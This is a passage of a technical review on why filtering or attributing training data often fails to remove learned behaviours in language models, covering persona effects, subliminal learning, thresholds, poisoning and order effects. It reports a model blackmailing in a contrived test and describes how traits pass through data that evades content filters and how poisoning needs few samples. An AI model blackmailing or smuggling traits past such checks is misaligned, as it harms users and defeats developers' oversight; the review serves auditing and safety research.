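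But filtering worked for only one of them. An existing habit alone therefore cannot explain the failure to filter out "your feelings are valid". The model learned it from something in the fine-tuning data, and none of the attribution methods found a tenth of the data whose removal undid this.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how filtering could fail to remove a behaviour that depends on a persona, even if the effects of documents add perfectly. Suppose a model answers either as an assistant, a persona that validates feelings in 40% of relevant answers, or in another way that never does. The log-odds of the assistant persona start at −5, and each of 25,000 documents adds 0.001 on average, for a final value of 20. If we remove the most influential 10% and each of these counts for three times the average, the log-odds fall to 12.5. The model still answers as an assistant more than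 99.99% of the time, so it still validates feelings in about 40% of relevant answers. If we instead train on a random third of the documents, the log-odds reach 3.3 and the model validates feelings in 39% of relevant answers.

In this example, the effects add in the log-odds of the persona, but not in the rate of the habit or its log-odds, because both level off once the persona is established. Measuring the habit on a better scale would not help. If this picture is right, a persona's habits should also weaken together, and Rosser and Lee observed that models with lower habit scores often gave fewer usable assistant answers. But the picture fits their model imperfectly. Only half of the model's answers were usable, so the persona was far from firmly established, and removing the right documents should still have had some effect.

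### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* tests the persona explanation on Gemini. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. A companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, reports that Google DeepMind fine-tuned two pretrained Gemini models on the Gemini SFT data and skipped the later reinforcement learning. The resulting models scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests. Pretraining and SFT together therefore account for most of these properties in Gemini, but this comparison does not show how much each contributes.

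Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) keeps the prompts the same and varies the source of the answers. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data and measured three traits: distress when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong, doubt that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test. The doubt about the date and the blackmail persisted with answers from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with OLMo's own answers, which came from two other models. Pretraining therefore had not made these two traits inevitable, and the model picked them up from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

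Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, regardless of who wrote the answers. Google DeepMind concludes that a single "Gemini-ness" is unlikely to explain all three traits, which is evidence against the simplest version of the persona view.

The researchers next looked for the prompts that mattered. For the doubt about the date, they guessed that these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date:

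| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo data | Present |
| OLMo data | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts left out | Gemini | Present |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to roleplay. The last row shows that the trait can persist without such sets, although Google DeepMind describes them as sufficient and necessary. A better reading is that the trait has at least two sources, Gemini's answers to the date prompts and its answers to the rest, either of which is enough to produce it. Using OLMo's answers to the date prompts removes one source and also adds examples of a model accepting the date, which apparently outweigh what the other prompts teach.

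Attribution by deletion would give the 734 prompts a score near zero, although changing their answers removes the trait. The usual datamodel records only whether a group is present, so it cannot distinguish changing the answers from leaving them as they are. It would need a separate variable for each version of the answers.

The researchers also mixed the two sets of answers at random. Doubt about the date rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share, while a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail. They treat the smooth curves as mild evidence for the persona view, but a proportional response is at least as easy to explain if each answer contributes a little, since a switch between personas could well have been more abrupt.

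### Traits with no visible trace in the data

In the Gemini experiment, someone reading the answers might have noticed their tone or their roleplay. Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

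1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves, say, cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model, which never sees the system prompt, trains on the remaining sequences.
5. Asked for its favourite animal, the student now often says that it is the cat.

No filter that looks for mentions of cats could prevent this. But Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to divergent tokens, the places where teacher and student would predict different digits. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss eliminated the effect. The cause was therefore separable, but finding it required access to the teacher.

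The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, with its default system prompt, on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured wolves. With adapters of rank 32, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning. The rate was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. Removing the system prompt at test time lowered the rank-32 rate to 12.9%. In their main experiments, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

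A related method needs no teacher to write anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a selection rule by Aden-Ali and colleagues for preference data, where each prompt x comes with a preferred answer y<sup>+</sup> and a rejected answer y<sup>−</sup>. Let s be a system prompt that describes a trait. The score of a pair is

$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

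which measures how much the trait would increase a model's preference for y<sup>+</sup>. Training on a subset selected by this score strengthened the trait, even though the pairs came from an existing dataset. Unlike the number sequences, these subsets also affected unrelated models. The pairs may each push only slightly in the same direction, in which case their effects could be nearly additive and there would still be no short list of culprits. An auditor could instead examine the set as a whole. A method called SALVE recovers written prompts that reflect the hidden trait from the selected data.

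### Bad examples that can replace each other

Redundancy can make a filter fail even when every example is openly bad and the scores are good. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained, with 12 runs for each filter:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
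|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The fine-tuning examples are largely redundant. The model rarely gave misaligned answers before this fine-tuning, so if the examples' effects added in percentage points, a random fifth of the data would account for about 9 of the 45 points. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing, and fine-tuning on only a random 5% of the examples (295) produced slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on the full set.

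Yet some examples mattered more than others. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The most influential group produced a rate of the broad behaviour about 20 percentage points higher than a random group of the same size did, and the least influential group produced a rate about 20 points lower. The influence scores therefore contained information about single examples, even though removing the top fifth helped so little. Part of the difference may reflect how well each model learned the narrow task, since training on the least influential 20% also lowered the rate of bad career advice, from about 95% to just under 80%.

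### An experiment to separate the explanations

When a filter fails despite good scores, there are three main explanations: the model learned the trait in an earlier stage, many documents each contribute a little, or several sources are each enough. They make different predictions:

| Test | Learned earlier | Many small contributions | Redundant sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on an unrelated slice of the data | Trait appears | Trait grows with the size of the slice | Trait appears only if the slice contains a source |
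| Start from an earlier checkpoint | Trait is weaker | Little change | Little change |
| Remove more and more of the top-scoring documents | Trait lasts as long as the persona does | Trait falls steadily | Trait lasts until few sources remain, then drops |

A decisive experiment would run all three tests on the same behaviour. It would train each of two starting checkpoints on several slices and amounts of data, repeat each run with different seeds, and track how often the model gives usable answers. Further runs would replace the answers in the suspected documents with answers from a model that lacks the trait. If the trait disappears when the answers are replaced but not when the documents are removed, as with Gemini's doubt about the date, the remaining data must be able to produce it.

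Rosser and Lee ran parts of this design. For the both-sides habit, they removed a growing share of the documents that the judge ranked highest, and the habit weakened no faster than when they removed documents at random. They also repeated some tests starting from the pretrained OLMo model, before mid-training, and trained it four times as long so that it would act as an assistant. Filtering then worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings at 10%, and training on a narrow slice reproduced the full set of habits less well. Both results suggest that mid-training supplied part of what the filters had failed to remove.

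The explanations can also be true together. OLMo's mid-training data included Tulu 3, an earlier fine-tuning collection that its developers reused for OLMo's fine-tuning set. Deleting a document from the fine-tuning set may therefore leave a copy in the mid-training data. In that case, the model has already learned the trait during mid-training, and the two stages are redundant sources of it.

### Small adapters, a small sample and better targets

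One reply to Rosser and Lee is that their training run was unlike a real one. A small adapter has less room to store many separate changes, so training it might favour broad shifts in persona. The results on subliminal learning show that the adapter's rank can determine whether a trait appears at all. Training on the full dataset might also teach specific habits that a 1% sample teaches only weakly. With only 100 questions per behaviour, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the evaluation could have missed a modest benefit of filtering.

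The Gemini results partly address this reply because deletion also failed in another model family. But the prompts came from the same OLMo collection, and neither experiment shows how filtering would affect full fine-tuning on millions of documents.

A different reply is that attribution had the wrong target. Ordinary influence functions ask which examples affect the loss on a particular answer, and the top results often share its wording but not the trait of interest. Kowal and colleagues instead measure influence on a concept. Let q be a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", and let a(x) be the activations on an input x. Concept Influence uses q<sup>⊤</sup>a(x) as the output in the influence formula, so the estimated effect of removing example j is

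$$\nabla\big(q^{\top}a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_j$$

For a question about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to text about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four mixtures, each half harmless data and half harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Concept Influence was the best of four methods at choosing which examples to remove or keep. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples often produced a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the model's "evil" score rose from about 1 to about 10. Part of this increase must come from leaving out the harmless half.

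Kowal and colleagues also derive faster versions. The simplest, Vector Filter, replaces the inverse Hessian and other matrices with the identity and scores each example by q<sup>⊤</sup>a. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, but it sometimes failed when the harmful data consisted of mistakes in mathematics. They recommend the faster versions when the training data resemble the situations of concern, and gradient-based methods when they differ.

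The test on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, is a better challenge to the pessimistic view. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. So a filter can improve a model even when nobody planted the bad examples. But keeping a chosen 5% is a far stronger intervention than removing a chosen 10%, and training on the full dataset had raised the "evil" score only slightly.

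Concept Influence does not fully answer Rosser and Lee. Their probe worked almost the same way as Vector Filter, scoring each document by its activation along a direction for the behaviour, and it failed on most of the broad habits. The full Concept Influence method might find better documents, but it still scores a group by adding up the scores of its examples, so a better target cannot by itself show that two sources can replace each other.

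### What an auditor can infer from filtering

If a behaviour survives filtering, the remaining data and the starting model are enough to produce it, but the deleted documents may still be a cause. Before blaming redundancy or an earlier training stage, the auditor should plant a known source of about the expected size and check that the same method finds it. Training on the suspected documents alone can also show that they are sufficient, even if they aren't necessary. A developer therefore should not treat a failed filter as evidence that a dataset is harmless, or reuse documents elsewhere because their removal score is near zero.

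If the behaviour disappears, the deleted group made a difference in that run, provided that deleting a random group of the same size did not have the same effect and the model still works as an assistant. The failed ethical-frameworks run would have looked like a success if nobody had checked that the model still worked. Adding the deleted documents to unrelated data, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal, strengthens the conclusion. It still does not confirm the scores of individual documents, since the judge succeeded in the control by removing almost the entire source.

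The conclusion may not hold for another model either. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that produced them and only partly transferred to other model families. An audit of a small open model can suggest which documents to examine in a larger model's training data, but checking their effect still requires retraining the larger model.

Deletion is most promising when the model can't learn the same thing elsewhere. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports on models trained from the start on data with hazardous biology filtered out. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of papers about biological risks, these models scored noticeably worse on a test of such knowledge than a model trained without the filtering. A model needs some source for facts about a pathogen, but it can pick up an assistant's manners from almost any conversation. For traits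 like these manners, the Gemini results suggest replacing the answers instead of deleting them, and then testing the retrained model for the trait.

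## How thresholds and combinations defeat scores for single examples

Summed scores can predict the effect of a small random deletion almost exactly, though even MAGIC gets less accurate as the deleted share grows. But the size of a change is a poor guide to whether a sum will fail. Sums fail when a behaviour needs a minimum number of similar examples, or when it needs several different pieces of information at once. Deleting six documents out of a million can make the sum wrong if the behaviour depends on how many of those six are present, while deleting thousands of unrelated documents may not.

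### The gap between a group and its members

Saunshi and colleagues derive an exact formula for the error of a sum. As in their work on linear datamodels, each example enters a random training set with probability p. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the average fall in v when we delete example i, and let Δ<sub>G</sub> be the average fall when we delete the whole group G. Then

$$\Delta_G = \sum_{i \in G} s_i \;-\; \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq G \\ |T| \ge 2}} (-1)^{|T|} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{|T|/2} a_T$$

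where a<sub>T</sub> is the coefficient on the set T after standardising each z<sub>i</sub>. The first sum is what an analyst gets by adding single scores. The rest, called the residual, contains every interaction within the group. Interactions with examples outside the group average out.

They also prove that the residual is at most

$$(1-p)^{-|G|/2}\,\sqrt{B_2 + B_3 + \cdots}$$

The square root is the typical error of the best linear datamodel on random training sets. The factor in front of it grows exponentially with the size of the group because random training sets rarely lack the whole group. With p = 0.9, one training set in a million lacks all six members of a group, so a datamodel can be badly wrong about those sets and still have a tiny average error. The factor is then 1,000, so a typical error of 0.001 allows an error of 1 on those sets, which is the full range of a probability.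 With p = 0.5, one set in 64 lacks all six, and the factor is only 8.

This is a worst case. Saunshi and colleagues point out that when Ilyas and colleagues deleted groups of pictures, the effects grew roughly in proportion to the number deleted, or more slowly.

### Six examples out of eleven

Some image classifiers seem to get an unusual test picture right only if they have seen enough closely related training pictures. Saunshi and colleagues model this as a threshold, where a behaviour appears if more than half of a special set of examples are present. Suppose the set has 11 examples, each included with probability 0.9. The behaviour then needs at least 6 of them.

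Deleting one example changes the outcome only if that example was present and exactly five of the other ten were too. The probability of this is

$$0.9 \times \binom{10}{5} \times 0.9^5 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.0013$$

Six such scores sum to about 0.008. But deleting six examples leaves at most five, so the behaviour always disappears. It was present in 99.97% of the random training sets, so the true effect of deleting them is 0.9997, more than 120 times the sum.

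| Examples deleted | Sum of single scores | True fall in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 46.8% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 99.97% |

Saunshi and colleagues show that, for large sets and p above one half, the ratio of the true effect to the sum grows exponentially with the number of deleted examples. Koh and colleagues had already warned that removing one point from a cluster might barely change a model, even when removing the whole cluster would change it noticeably.

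The usual checks would miss the problem. Only about one random training set in 3,400 produces a model without the behaviour, so an analyst who retrained a thousand models would probably see the behaviour in all of them. Interactions make up 0.03% of the average squared output, so the linear fit also looks excellent on the measure that Saunshi and colleagues bound using noise stability.

An analyst would easily notice these examples if the training sets were smaller. With p = 0.5, the behaviour appears in half of the sets, the six scores sum to 0.74, and the true effect is 0.50. But the same datamodel would be misleading about the full dataset. Its coefficients are 0.25 each, so it predicts that deleting four of the 11 examples would almost eliminate the behaviour, when the remaining seven are more than enough to produce it.

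Another option is to recalculate the scores after each deletion. In the example, the next deletion lowers the behaviour by 0.1 points at first, by 11 points once three examples are gone, and by 53 points once five are gone. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied how to find the group of examples whose removal changes a model most, and found that this adaptive method outperforms picking the top of a fixed list because it captures interactions between examples. The method still needs a first score large enough to detect, and 0.1 points could easily be indistinguishable from the noise between training runs.

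### The same threshold in log-odds

A real threshold is probably smoother. Suppose the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, with log-odds of 2(n − 5.5) when n of the 11 examples are present. Each example then adds 2 to the log-odds, whichever others are present. Deleting six from the full set lowers the log-odds from 11 to −1, which matches the sum of the six scores, 12. The probability falls from 99.998% to 27%, a drop of about 73 percentage points, while six times the effect of a single deletion is only 0.06 points.

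Saunshi and colleagues prove that scores for single examples add exactly in log-odds for any curve of this kind. This supports their explanation of why datamodels fit margins so well.

Influence functions also cannot use right-or-wrong measures directly, because the gradient of such a measure is zero wherever it exists. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which training sentences teach a model grammar. They tested whether the model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. To calculate influence, they replaced this yes-or-no result with a smooth function of the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities.

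An overseer can't always do the same. The model's probabilities give the log-odds of a fixed answer, but a behaviour such as giving dangerous advice covers countless possible answers, so the overseer has to sample answers and count how many show the behaviour. In the example, deleting one of the 11 training examples raises the number of answers without the behaviour from 17 to 123 per million. Measuring that difference would take hundreds of thousands of answers from each model.

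Decisions also depend on the rate itself. Users would never notice a fall in log-odds from 11 to 9, but a fall of the same size from 1 to −1 takes the behaviour from 73% of answers to 27%. The overseer can add scores in log-odds and convert the total back into a rate, but small errors in the scores matter most near the threshold. If every score in the example were 10% too high, the predicted rate after deleting six examples would be 10% instead of 27%.

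Log-odds also help only when the examples push along a single scale. Suppose two facts have two sources each. Every pair of sources has the same summed score, but only pairs with one source for each fact supply both facts. Log-odds can't separate these pairs from the others, because any order-preserving change of scale gives equal sums the same outcome.

### Thresholds in data mixtures

Thresholds also appear in real training runs. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained language models of various sizes on the mixture. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthplace is", and checked whether it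 completed the sentence exactly.

Accuracy stayed near zero until the share of biographies in the mixture, called the mixing ratio, passed a threshold. For models with 70 million weights and 320,000 biographies, accuracy was near zero up to a ratio of 25% and began to rise steadily only above 30%. For models with 410 million weights and 1.28 million biographies, it was near zero at 30% and reached 80% at a ratio of 40%. Similarly, at a fixed ratio, accuracy stayed near zero until the model reached a critical size, then quickly rose above 60%.

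More training did not remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long at a ratio of 20%. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. The jumps also appeared in the validation loss, so the strict scoring of answers did not cause them.

Adding data could even reduce what a model learned. With all 1.28 million biographies, the larger model learned almost nothing at a ratio of 30%. Gu and colleagues then kept only a random subset of the biographies, so the model saw each one more often. Accuracy rose to 23.5% with 25% of the biographies and to 39.8% with 56.25%, but it was near zero with 62.5%, which added only 80,000 biographies of the same kind. If each biography had made a helpful contribution and these contributions had simply added up, accuracy could not have fallen.

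### Why a model may ignore a whole dataset

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds in terms of how a model should divide its limited capacity between the biographies and web text. Each bit of capacity should store a little more about whichever one lowers the average loss more.

Suppose a fact makes up a fraction f of the training mixture. Storing one bit about it saves one bit of loss whenever it comes up, so the average saving is f. For web text, they assume the usual power law, in which the loss falls with capacity M as C + AM<sup>−α</sup>. If biographies are a small part of the mixture, one more bit spent on web text saves about

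$$A\alpha\, M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A small model has many common patterns in web text still to learn, so this value is high and the facts are not worth storing. As the model grows, the value falls. The facts become worth learning when f exceeds it, so the threshold frequency is

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

All the biographies are equally frequent, so they become worth storing at the same point. That is why accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually.

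To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared with widely varying frequencies and found the frequency at which accuracy first dropped below 80%. From the loss on web text, they estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but they measured an exponent of 1.152. In three families of publicly available models, the popularity a fact needed for a model to know it also generally followed a power law in model size, though the slopes differed. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, a rough substitute for how often a fact appears in the training data.

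This complicates the use of small models to judge data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models predicted larger models' losses well on most tests, but a small model below the threshold gives no signal. An auditor who scored a dataset of facts with such a model could give every document a score near zero, even though a larger model would learn most of the facts.

Filters have the same problem. The measured exponent implies that a model ten times larger has a threshold about 14 times lower. Suppose a fact is just frequent enough for a small model to learn. Removing 90% of its mentions would stop that model from learning it, but the remaining 10% would be enough for the larger model.

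Real data are less uniform than these biographies. Gu and colleagues expect different kinds of knowledge to have different thresholds, which would blur the jump across a whole dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple model of this, in which a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. Its total loss can fall smoothly while each rare skill appears suddenly. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the effects of training data on any particular ability add up.

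However, not every predicted threshold appears. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) tested a theory from linguistics that learners adopt a rule only if it has few enough exceptions. In small language models trained on artificial data, accuracy declined gradually as the proportion of exceptions rose, with no significant drop at the predicted threshold.

### Facts that no document states

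Counting similar examples is not enough when the training documents supply different parts of the answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact that appears in none of their training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each unnamed city, which was identified only by a label such as "City 50337". The examples gave distances and directions between that city and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model then had to say which city the label stood for, without seeing any of the distances again or writing out its reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time.

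In a different test, each training document gave the result of one coin flip, and the model had to tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time. Even the best statistical method needs at least 122 flips to do this with 90% confidence. After fine-tuning, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models identified the right coin, as measured by the probability they assigned to the higher bias.

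The coin test shows that scattered evidence can add up exactly, even when each flip is only weak evidence. For an ideal statistician, each head moves the log-odds towards the 80% coin by 0.13, and each tail moves them towards the 70% coin by 0.41.

Another of their tasks shows a true interaction. Each variable is 0 or 1, and each training document states only whether the sum of several variables is odd or even. Suppose three documents do this for X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + X<sub>3</sub>, X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + X<sub>4</sub> and X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>3</sub> + X<sub>4</sub>. Adding all three sums gives 3X<sub>1</sub> plus an even number, which reveals X<sub>1</sub>. With only one or two of the documents, X<sub>1</sub> is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This is the product z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>z<sub>3</sub> from the theorem about questions that need k facts, so scores from adding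 each document on its own would all be zero. On tasks of this kind, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

The ability was unreliable. The models failed to learn some simple functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, and did poorly when two functions were mixed without labels. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of that time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both are now far behind the best models.

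Later work found more cases. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to interpret later training data, so the pieces that combine can come from different stages of training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a result by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it came from that century.

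Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated some of these tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model. They found that a small LoRA adapter often did little more than add one fixed direction to the model's activations, and that training such a direction from scratch also produced the inference. They suggest that the model already represents concepts such as risk or a particular city, and that fine-tuning moves its activations towards the right concept. If so, each document could push the activations in much the same direction, and the documents' effects might nearly add up.

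The evidence for this is mixed. On the city and function tasks, adapters on every layer almost entirely failed to produce the inference, but an adapter on one well-chosen layer succeeded. Different random seeds also led to quite different directions for the same function.

### Deleting the sentences that state a fact

If models can piece facts together, they should sometimes learn a fact even when the sentences that state it are deleted from the training data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by retraining small GPT-2 models. For each fact that a model had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. If either name was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone.

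After the deletion and retraining, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, for one trained on Wikipedia. These are net figures, and the underlying changes were larger. The original Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. The retrained model got 261 of those wrong, so roughly 60% survived, but it also got about 160 others right that the original had missed. Some facts probably survived because the search missed alternative names, and a model can also guess well from related facts.

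The new correct answers also result from interactions. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that removing sentences about Warsaw also makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked about other capitals, so it may correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic. A score that measured only how the Warsaw sentences affect the question about Poland would not include this effect.

Grammar was easier to remove. English allows "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore", and the largest model preferred the correct version of such pairs 86% of the time. Without the sentences that show this pattern in its training data, it chose the correct version 54% of the time, close to chance.

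Dai and colleagues looked for the indirect evidence that remains after this kind of deletion. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the sentences that contained the pattern and used influence functions to rank the rest. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the training sentences, and retrained. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. When they removed the indirect evidence for a different pattern, the median fall was only 0.3 points.

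Single scores succeeded here. Dai and colleagues chose the sentences one at a time, and retraining confirmed that the group mattered, though they did not test whether the scores predicted the size of the fall. Influence functions could therefore help find relevant documents that a topic filter would miss.

### Filters that read one document at a time

Most filters for pretraining data judge each document separately. In EleutherAI's filter for hazardous biology, a document with no more than two terms from a list of suspicious words passes without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this step. The filter then runs a small language model on each remaining document to determine whether to remove it.

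A filter that scores documents one at a time can catch a paper that describes a hazardous procedure, but not a set of documents that reveal the procedure only when combined, because each is harmless alone. A more accurate classifier would not help, since it would still judge each document separately. A stricter one would have to remove the ordinary science that supplies the pieces. Still, EleutherAI's filter did reduce hazardous knowledge, so in that case whatever evidence remained in the training data was not enough to restore it.

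*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* finds that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, and removing only those passages keeps more useful text. But a filter that judges tokens by their own content cannot detect a combination spread over several documents. Searching for exact copies of a forbidden text has a similar limit, as the title of *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) suggests.

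Thresholds also change how a developer should judge a filter's accuracy. If 110 documents in a dataset teach a behaviour and any 6 are enough for a model to learn it, a filter that catches 90% of them leaves 11, and the model still learns the behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that some harmful effects depend on the number of bad examples and not on their share of the data. Adding clean data may therefore not weaken these effects.

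Developers can instead accept that some harmful documents will get through and control where the model stores what it learns from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses methods that direct the updates from documents labelled harmful into a designated part of the network, which developers can later remove. Updates from unlabelled harmful documents partly end up there too. The paper cites a result in which this still worked when only half of the harmful examples were labelled, a level at which ordinary filtering fails.

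Whichever method a developer uses, only testing the trained model for the unwanted knowledge covers combinations nobody thought to look for. The developer should run that test on the full-size model, because a smaller one may be below the threshold for learning the same facts.

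## Whether the order of training matters

Influence functions, linear datamodels and merged task vectors add up the effects of different parts of the training data, so they ignore the order in which the data was used. But each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. If swapping two parts of the data changes the final model, one fixed set of scores cannot be right for both orders.

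### Two steps in two orders

Take two training examples. Let g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub> be the gradients of their losses at the starting weights θ<sub>0</sub>, H<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>2</sub> the Hessians there, and η the learning rate. A step on example 1 moves the weights to θ<sub>0</sub> − ηg<sub>1</sub>. At that point, the gradient on example 2 is approximately g<sub>2</sub> − ηH<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub>, so a step on example 2 leads to

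$$\theta_{12} \approx \theta_0 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1$$

The reverse order gives the same expression with H<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub> in the last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\theta_{12} - \theta_{21} \approx \eta^2\,(H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2)$$

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that for smooth losses the remaining error is of order η³. The separate effects of the two examples are the same in either order, so order matters only because a step on one example changes the gradient on the other.

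Finding no order effect in an experiment does not show that the effects add up. If the two examples are identical, the two Hessian terms are equal and swapping the examples changes nothing. But their joint effect can be less than the sum of their separate effects, as it was for the two identical datasets in the task-vector example.

### When the difference accumulates

Suppose a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0. Example 1 has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and example 2 has the loss ½(θ + 1)², so the gradients at 0 are −1 and +1 and both Hessians are 1. With η = 0.1, a step on example 1 moves the weight to 0.1, and a step on example 2 then moves it to −0.01. In the reverse order, the weight ends at +0.01. The formula gives the exact difference between the first result and the second, 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02.

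With more steps, the schedule makes a large difference:

| Steps on each example | Final weight, example 1 first | Final weight, example 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 10, alternating | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 10, in two blocks | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| 100, in two blocks | −1.00 | +1.00 |

If a model trains on one example for a block of k steps and then on another for k steps, every step on the first comes before every step on the second. That makes k² pairs of steps, so the order effect starts out proportional to (ηk)², where η is the learning rate. If the steps alternate between the examples, most pairs cancel and the effect is proportional to η²k. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the order effect for alternating data but leaves it about the same for blocks.

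The order of two training examples has a negligible effect when training is short and the weight updates are small, when the data are well shuffled, or when the examples depend on different weights. Order effects accumulate when conflicting data arrive in long, separate stages, as they can when fine-tuning follows pretraining.

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) notes that order doesn't affect the final solution if the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. This holds only if training keeps returning to all the data with a shrinking learning rate. Both losses in the example are convex, but the weight ends up where the last of the two 100-step blocks put it. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so order can also determine which of many minima training approaches.

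Sweeney tested the formula on language models by using it to predict which order of two data sources would give the lower loss on a third. For instruction data, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time after one step on each source and 73.1% after 20 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. In a longer test with Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell from 93.0% after one step to 65.3% after 50. For three sources, adding up the pairwise predictions identified the best of the six possible orders 87.5% of the time. Order effects are thus regular enough to model over a small number of steps, but these tests trained only 1–2% of each language model's weights and used plain gradient descent.

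### Optimizers with memory

With AdamW, the running average of past gradients typically retains 90% of its old value at each step, so a gradient has a tenth of its effect immediately and the rest over later steps. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculates that after a window of 16 steps, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 and the last 0.100. Swapping them therefore changes the result in proportion to the learning rate, η, instead of η². A learning rate that changes during training has a similar effect because it also weights early and late data differently.

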